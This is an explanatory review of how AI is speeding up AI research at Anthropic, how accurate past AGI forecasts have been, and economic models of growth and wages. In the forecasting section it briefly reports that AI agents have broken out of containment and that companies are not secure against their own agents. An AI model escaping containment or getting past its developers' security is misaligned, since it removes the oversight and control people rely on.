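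*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be the most important finding for the loop, but Anthropic redacted the details, along with most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the matter even if it were public.

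One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe.

The company's public estimate was lower. Its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached 2x. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

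### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

A new method can also speed up progress without a feedback loop. Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, by 40% on METR's time horizons according to Epoch AI, even though AI could do very little AI research then. A similar change of method could explain part of the later acceleration, though METR saw internal data on training methods and still attributed most of it to AI.

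A more specific alternative explanation is that researchers got more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power when they suddenly have more ideas to test. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives AI 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's true share is below half.

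Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from its accounts, so his figure is no firmer than METR's. It is also debatable whether AI should get the credit for those chips, since the company needed them only because AI had made its researchers so productive. Separating gains due to AI from gains due to chips still matters for the future, because software can spread to every researcher overnight, whereas new data centres take years to build. If each turn of the loop needs more chips as well as better AI, the loop can't run much faster than the chip supply grows.

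### Why faster employees don't build models equally fast

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect than METR found. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

Both figures could be right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling. Models improve because researchers find better algorithms and companies train on more chips. If each normally contributes half of the improvement and the chips keep growing at their old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up came from AI.

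Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't grow any faster, progress on algorithms rises only with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace of AI progress would therefore require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. They would also use up easy ideas sooner, so their speedup would have to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra roughly estimates the total speedup needed at 10x, close to what the staff reported.

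The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are rough. Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10x is plausible, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%. Correcting 12x for an error of the same proportion gives about 8x, which is still a very large speed-up.

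AI coding tools have improved greatly since that trial, and METR's later study found small speedups, which METR thinks understate the real ones. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR 2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

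Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the answers provided little evidence either way about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Other company figures measure activity more than progress. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. OpenAI's count of agent workdays has the same weakness. More relevant is Anthropic's estimate, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from the company's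 data that Claude will be leading its research by mid-2027. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, and the tasks still left to people may be the hardest to hand over.

### The case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, predicted the falling price of solar power long before most people noticed it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, let alone run away.

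A loop has a strength of 1 if each improvement in AI leads, through better research, to another improvement of the same size. By Naam's estimate, today's loop therefore has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a 10% improvement leads to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total approaching 12.5%. In the simple growth model, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1 / (1 − s), which is only 1.25 when s is 0.2.

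If METR's guess about AI's share is right, its findings suggest a stronger loop. AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which gives a strength of about 0.4 by the same formula. This is well above Naam's figure but less than half of what an explosion requires. At the low end of METR's range, where AI made progress only 1.2 times as fast, the strength is about 0.17 and Naam is right. But the formula applies to a pace that has settled, and Anthropic's has had only a year to change. Its current speed could be a temporary burst from a sudden supply of AI labour, or an early point on a rising curve.

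Naam argued in September, before METR published its assessment, that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Anthropic's doubled pace weakens that argument, though a doubling is still far from runaway acceleration. His stronger point is that companies have needed exponentially more people and chips to keep progress steady. When those can no longer grow so quickly, companies may need better AI just to maintain the old pace. Cotra believes runaway acceleration could begin soon, but her calculation contains the same problem, because the speed-up in labour has to keep growing just to keep progress twice as fast.

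Most of this concerns today's loop, in which people still do much of the work. The loop should strengthen as AI takes over more of the tasks that hold it back. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) multiplies the strengths of the links in the loop and finds, in a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that it is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. For example, suppose a 1% better model provides 2% more research labour, this adds 1% to total research effort, and that makes the next model 0.4% better. The overall strength is then 0.4. If the same improvement provided five times as much extra labour and the other links stayed the same, the strength would be 2. A weak loop today is therefore only limited reassurance about a company where AI does nearly all the work.

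Davidson (2026) thinks, in *Updates from METR report*, that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he expected. He considers them only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence on a fixed supply of chips. This seems right, because METR observed a company that was still hiring people and could still add chips. No one has yet observed AI research progress without human staff or additional chips.

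### Whether better AI research leads to better everything

A self-sustaining loop could still produce something less than general superintelligence. In Wu's model, narrow ability, such as scoring well on benchmarks of AI research, can rise without the broad ability to do economically valuable work. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also questions the common assumption that general superintelligence will arrive shortly after AI automates AI research. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it.

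Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's on X, raises the same worry in practical terms. Before AI can improve a score, someone has to turn a vague aim such as "good judgement" into a score that a model can't cheat on, and she thinks this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which is what pretraining improves. He also suggests tests that don't depend on a particular training method, such as whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

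The prediction score works for pretraining, where a company can measure small improvements every day. The relativity test would be interesting, but it would require a separate training run, and a researcher would learn little from it until a model was close to succeeding. A company couldn't use either score to find out whether its model had become better at editing films.

Patel paid for a study, done with the Princeton student Jerry Han, that compared the public text collections and network designs of 2019 to 2026. Surprisingly, better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic text, which required no expertise in subjects such as law or medicine. AI that is good at machine learning could presumably do the same. However, the largest recent gains have come from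 post-training, which requires realistic tasks and reliable graders. Machine-learning skill is enough to build those for programming exercises, but probably not for legal work such as a divorce settlement.

### Telling steady progress from a runaway

The next year should help show how strong the loop is, if someone measures the right things. The simplest check is whether Anthropic's pace stays at about twice the old rate or keeps rising. If the pace itself doubled every year from October 2026, it would pass 2.8 times the old rate, the top of METR's interval, by about April 2027. If it grew by only 20% a year, it would not pass that level until the summer of 2028, and noise in the scores could easily hide the rise until then.

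Such a comparison needs harder tests, because Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum scores on more and more of the benchmarks in its index. It also needs the dates when staff first used each internal model. In one version of its analysis of the public data, Epoch AI draws a line between successive record-setting models so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. It then fits eight curves, starting with one that assumes a constant rate, to see which describes the data best.

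A rising pace would still not prove that the loop sustains itself. A company could produce the same rise by buying chips more quickly, so it would have to report the computing power used for experiments separately from that used for final training runs. It could also randomly assign some of its research teams to work with last quarter's model and others to have twice their usual chips. If the newer model helped much more than the extra chips, computing power would look like a weak constraint. If teams with better AI mostly ended up with more experiments waiting for the same chips, Naam's scepticism would look much stronger.

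The effort needed to find new ideas matters just as much. A company could record how much labour and experimentation went into each improvement in training efficiency. For progress to run away, AI's contribution would have to grow faster than that effort and extend to the parts of the work that people still do. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". A model that found and tested a major improvement to training without help would be stronger evidence for the feedback loop than another rise in the amount of code.

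Outsiders can check some of this without AI companies' permission. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have used public records to check whether language models have sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But public records don't show how many chips or people a company used, which is why Wu's paper lists figures that AI companies could feasibly measure and share. Anthropic let METR see many internal figures and then redacted most of the important ones. Unless companies publish more, outsiders may not be able to distinguish runaway progress from steady but expensive progress until well after the runaway has begun.

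## How accurate past forecasts have been

Outsiders can't yet measure the feedback loop well, so much of the argument about dates is about whose judgement to trust. Past forecasts are one guide, and the most famous early ones failed. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". The same year, the mathematician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, far cleverer than any person, before the twentieth century ended. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

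Later forecasters predicted when AGI would arrive by comparing computers with the brain. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000 and got the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good record compared with other forecasts of the time. Still, Moravec's first date was at least 16 years too early, and it is too soon to judge his 2040 date or the late-2020s forecasts.

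### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, and stopped a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

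| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so one surprise can't prove a forecast wrong. A fairer test is to compare the probabilities the two groups gave to what actually happened. For the olympiad result, the experts' probability was 3.7 times the other group's. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the results were independent. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the true figure is much smaller.

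The experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

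Other assessments of AI experts' forecasts are mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey six years after 352 AI scientists had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their predictions "just right" overall. A forum post that the journalist Kelsey Piper helped to draft concluded that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

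People who follow AI closely have forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of these people expected AI to be able to do every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 40% | 40.7% |
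| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real Python software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually enthusiastic about AI, yet they expected only half the revenue. They also expected far more public concern than there was.

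The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was further off. Todd, who was more bullish than most of its members, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so that spring. In Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less.

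Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly all forecasters. The AI researchers who expected a machine to solve a famous open problem in about 2054 were the least accurate, but others did poorly too. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the yearly chance were constant, it would be about 6%, so such a result in 2026 would have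 surprised the panel. Its members also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave 81% or more, and another quarter 30% or less. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is December 2035, but only 17 people have answered, and the question also requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

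### How the AI 2027 forecasters graded themselves

The AI Futures Project compares the pace of real progress with the pace in its scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario was published in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, and it had a leading AI company reaching $500 billion that June. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, six months after publication instead of two, so by this measure real progress was about a third as fast as in the scenario.

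In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% after grouping the predictions by category. Without the grouping, the average was 75% and the median 84%. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method.

Its forecasters got several things nearly right. They predicted that OpenAI would have annualised revenue of $18 billion by late 2025, and it had about $20 billion. They expected Chinese models to be about six months behind the best American ones in mid-2026, and the gap was about seven.

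They were wrong about other things:

- They expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%.
- In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for chips. There is no sign that this has happened.
- They thought the leading American company would by now be secure against criminal hackers and its own disgruntled staff. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI deserves that rating, because neither is secure against its own AI agents.
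- The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, at least according to the survey they chose as a measure.

The forecast's published graph also contained a mistake. Actual time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace the forecast's model should have produced.

The forecasters gave themselves these grades, and they changed their method between one grade and the next. In August they dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the slowest to come true. This may explain part of the rise from 65%. A single grade also doesn't show how quickly one measure can change. AI's effect on the speed of research was far behind the scenario in August, but in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead.

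### How their dates moved

The AI Futures Project has changed both its dates and the milestones it emphasises, so a fair history has to keep the milestones apart.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2030 | 2035 |
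| January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | – |
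| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In 2025, the forecasters moved their dates later, more because they had a new forecasting model than because they had new evidence. They had decided that, until AI could do all the coding, it would speed up research less than they had previously thought. METR's report in November 2026 contradicted that assumption.

New evidence had more to do with the forecast's move back toward earlier dates in April 2026, when METR's data showed time horizons doubling faster. But the AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that change moves the forecast by about six months, or roughly a third of the total move. Since August the dates have assumed no deliberate slowdown, so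 they aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

Forecasters who learn from evidence will change their forecasts, so frequent revision isn't a fault in itself. But they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, because if they could, they should already have made it. Lifland's older forecasts do worse by this standard than his recent ones. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and by April 2025 he had moved it earlier five times in a row, to 2031. According to the AI Futures Project's history, in 2021 he was discounting early dates because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them. He seems to have discounted them too much and then corrected too slowly.

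The dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and Lifland's are now earlier than when *AI 2027* came out. His median then for a superhuman coder, an easier milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, was 2030. Each change had a stated reason, some of them good, but a reader who acted on every update would have become less worried in January 2026 and much more worried in November. Forecasters can move a date by two years because they rebuilt a model or because one report surprised them, so their medians are much less certain than a single year suggests.

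### Deadlines that passed

Company leaders and other optimists have made many AI forecasts that did not come true on time. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, recalls that Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. AI did not reach that level by then. In August 2026 Musk said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars both times and says Musk never replied.

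*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous tally of the "loudest" predictions, had settled five of its eleven by September and marked four as missed. The four were Musk's, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The only correct prediction was the olympiad gold medal. Loud predictions are often bad ones, so this one-in-five success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

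Some misses were much worse than others. Radiologists are still working five years after Hinton's deadline. Amodei's prediction was wrong for the world's code, but it had come true inside Anthropic within about a year of the deadline. Todd suggests that when a company leader says six months, the wait will be six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as forecast. In September 2026, OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was 18 months away. Applying Todd's adjustment gives a range from March 2028 to March 2031.

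Critics have also been wrong. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Other sceptics avoided being proved wrong by changing the test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago he and even his most conservative computer science colleagues would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment, and AI solving Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that people respond by naming some new feat and promising to reconsider once AI achieves it.

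Sceptics correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by now. Their success isn't evidence for late AGI dates in particular, because many people who expected AGI early also expected little economic change by 2026.

### What a good record is worth

There is little evidence that people who forecast benchmarks accurately are also more reliable about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected AI to be able to do every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

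Epoch AI suggests that Lifland and Ege Erdil differ greatly in their AGI dates largely because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean, rather than how fast the scores will rise. Two forecasters can therefore make the same benchmark predictions, and be graded equally accurate, while expecting AGI at very different times. Forecasting questions also have to be written years in advance, and tests with clear scores are the easiest to ask about, so the graded record mostly covers the kind of work at which AI improves fastest.

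For the same reason, it would be a mistake to correct everyone's AGI dates by the size of their benchmark errors. Todd thought AI would take more than five years to master FrontierMath, and it took about one. If the expert panel's dates were wrong by the same factor, its 24-year wait for AGI would shrink to about five years, and its median would move from 2050 to 2031. But much of that wait is for reliable judgement in open-ended work and for approval to sell the system, and neither has to come early just because progress in mathematics did. The record justifies moving the panel's date earlier, but it doesn't show by how much.

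Revenue is a better check on these forecasts than test scores, because customers pay for work they value. Both the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey and the superforecasters on the panel underestimated it. This is the best evidence in the record that the forecasters who expected slower progress were wrong about more than test scores.

Incentives may also bias forecasts. Marcus argues that Musk's predictions push up his companies' share prices. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause, and early dates make a pause look more urgent. Critics also have reputations to protect. These incentives don't make a forecast wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer forecasters who publish probabilities, explain why they revise them and publicly grade their past forecasts, as Todd and the AI Futures Project do.

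Probabilities are useful only if they match how often people turn out to be right. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer for 2027. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. He found the same overconfidence on every question.

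Several bolder forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic once predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which a Redwood Research post rated about 6% likely. The AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably exist by the end of that year if nobody slowed development. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. The AI experts gave it 9%, though only five of them answered the question.

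## What early and late arrival imply for growth, wages and jobs

Even a correct date for AGI would leave its economic effects uncertain. To project growth from that date, economists have to assume how much of the economy's work AI can do by then, how much it saves on that work, and how much the work it can't do limits overall growth. These assumptions vary so widely that projections for AI that outperforms people at most tasks range from growth of 3.5% a year to an economy that doubles every four years.

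### Multiplying tasks by savings

Most projections use a task-based model, which treats output as the result of many tasks, such as drafting a contract or checking an invoice. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by roughly their share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them. This rule follows from Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics that holds for small changes.

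Daron Acemoglu did the best-known calculation of this kind in 2024 and published it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He starts from an estimate that AI could do or speed up about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. Companies would find this worthwhile for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the total. Experiments suggested that AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task, but labour is only a little over half of all costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

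The other rows of this table change his inputs:

| Share of tasks | Saving on each | Gain over ten years | Added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3 points |

In this calculation, the timeline determines both what share of tasks AI can do by a given year and how many years the gain takes. A 25% gain adds 2.3 percentage points to annual growth if it arrives within ten years, but only 0.7 points if it takes thirty.

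Acemoglu's share of tasks already looks too low. AI was helping with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, though that figure doesn't weight tasks by value or show how much AI saved. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel had earlier disputed his inputs and, using different ones, got 0.7 points a year, ten times his result (cited in Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). But the method isn't suitable for AGI whatever the inputs, because Hulten's theorem doesn't cover changes as large as those in the last row. The method also leaves out inventions that AI might produce.

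### The tasks that are left

When AI makes a task nearly free, the economy gains less than the improvement would suggest, because other tasks still limit total output. A restaurant with infinitely fast waiters can't serve more meals than its cooks can prepare. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls these other tasks "weak links".

The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how much the tasks AI doesn't do limit output. It measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI does half of the economy's work, measured by cost. If AI makes that half ten times as productive, and nothing else changes, total output rises 1.8 times. If AI makes it infinitely productive, output only doubles.

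Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti give a general formula for the infinite case, where s is the share of GDP that goes to the automated tasks:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Work that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +3% |
| Half of all paid work (33% of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +84% |
| Nearly everything (95% of GDP) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 89 times |

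The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough version of AI that can do any remote worker's job. With their preferred σ of 0.3, AGI that couldn't do physical work would make the economy less than a fifth larger, however capable it was at other work. This assumes that the displaced office workers produce nothing. If they all moved into physical work and were as productive as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%. How well people can change jobs therefore affects growth as well as their own incomes.

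The formula gives a one-off gain, so Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation helps produce ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their previous trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, incomes would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

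The historical evidence behind these paths is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in past decades, a step they call "heroic". Their central finding is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that figure drops to 0.1 points.

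Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate much until AI has removed "the vast majority of the weak links". The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) takes this as a strong reason to expect AI to have a modest effect for a decade or two, even if it keeps improving rapidly. That conclusion depends on how many weak links remain. Growth could stay slow even if AI that can do only AI research, or only office work, arrives early. Slow growth after the early arrival of AI and robots that can do everything would require people to choose not to use them.

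### If machines can do nearly everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how wages change as automation approaches 100%. In their model, people can do every task, while machines can do tasks up to a certain complexity, which rises over time. Wages stay high as long as workers are scarce relative to the tasks that only people can do. If automation outpaces investment in new machines and other capital, there are soon more workers than those tasks need. Some people must then compete with machines, and everyone's pay falls to the cost of using a machine for that work.

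| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

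The model's starting values imply that the collapse takes wages to about 36% of their initial level. Total output meanwhile grows by 18% a year once automation is complete. That number comes directly from four assumptions:

growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 18%

A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, ρ is people's impatience to consume, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to growth. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 a year instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%. In this model, an earlier AGI date brings the boom and the wage collapse forward but doesn't change the economy's eventual growth rate, because the date doesn't appear in the equation.

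Wages can also collapse without making the average household poorer, because the households in the model own the machines. In reality, many people own little besides their ability to work. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. But a shortage of something that can't be produced, such as land or minerals, could eventually cause both output and wages to stagnate.

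Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) comes closest to converting a timeline into a growth forecast. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase the effective compute available for AI. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model's default version can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. In a more cautious version, which adds obstacles such as displaced workers being unable to change jobs, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

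GATE includes weak links, but they restrain output much less at its default setting, which is equivalent to a σ of about 0.6 (the last column of the earlier table). It also assumes that software can do physical work without robots. The default version recommended spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025 and predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They think growth accelerates in so many versions of the model that economists shouldn't confidently rule it out. That is fair, but GATE's dates and growth rates aren't usable as forecasts. The model also has no wages or prices, so it can't show who would gain.

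### What economists expect

Economists' own forecasts were much lower. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the American economy both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

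The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years to each date.

| Group | Overall, 2030 | If rapid, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | If rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's 80% range for growth in 2050 runs from 1% to 7%. Even 7% is far below the growth in GATE or in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. Still, an extra percentage point of growth compounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the rapid scenario than under the economists' overall forecast.

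The economists expect AI to reduce the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in 2025. Their median forecasts for 2050, reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, are 59.2% if AI progress is slow, 57% if it is moderate and 55% if it is rapid. They attribute about half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Much of the fall would happen anyway as the population ages.

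The economists' reasons for expecting modest growth include slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, trade wars and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, when companies would have had 20 years to adopt machines that were better than people at most things. A median growth forecast of 3.5% for 2050 seems to require that many weak links remain, that governments or customers refuse to let machines do much of the work, or that some disaster occurs.

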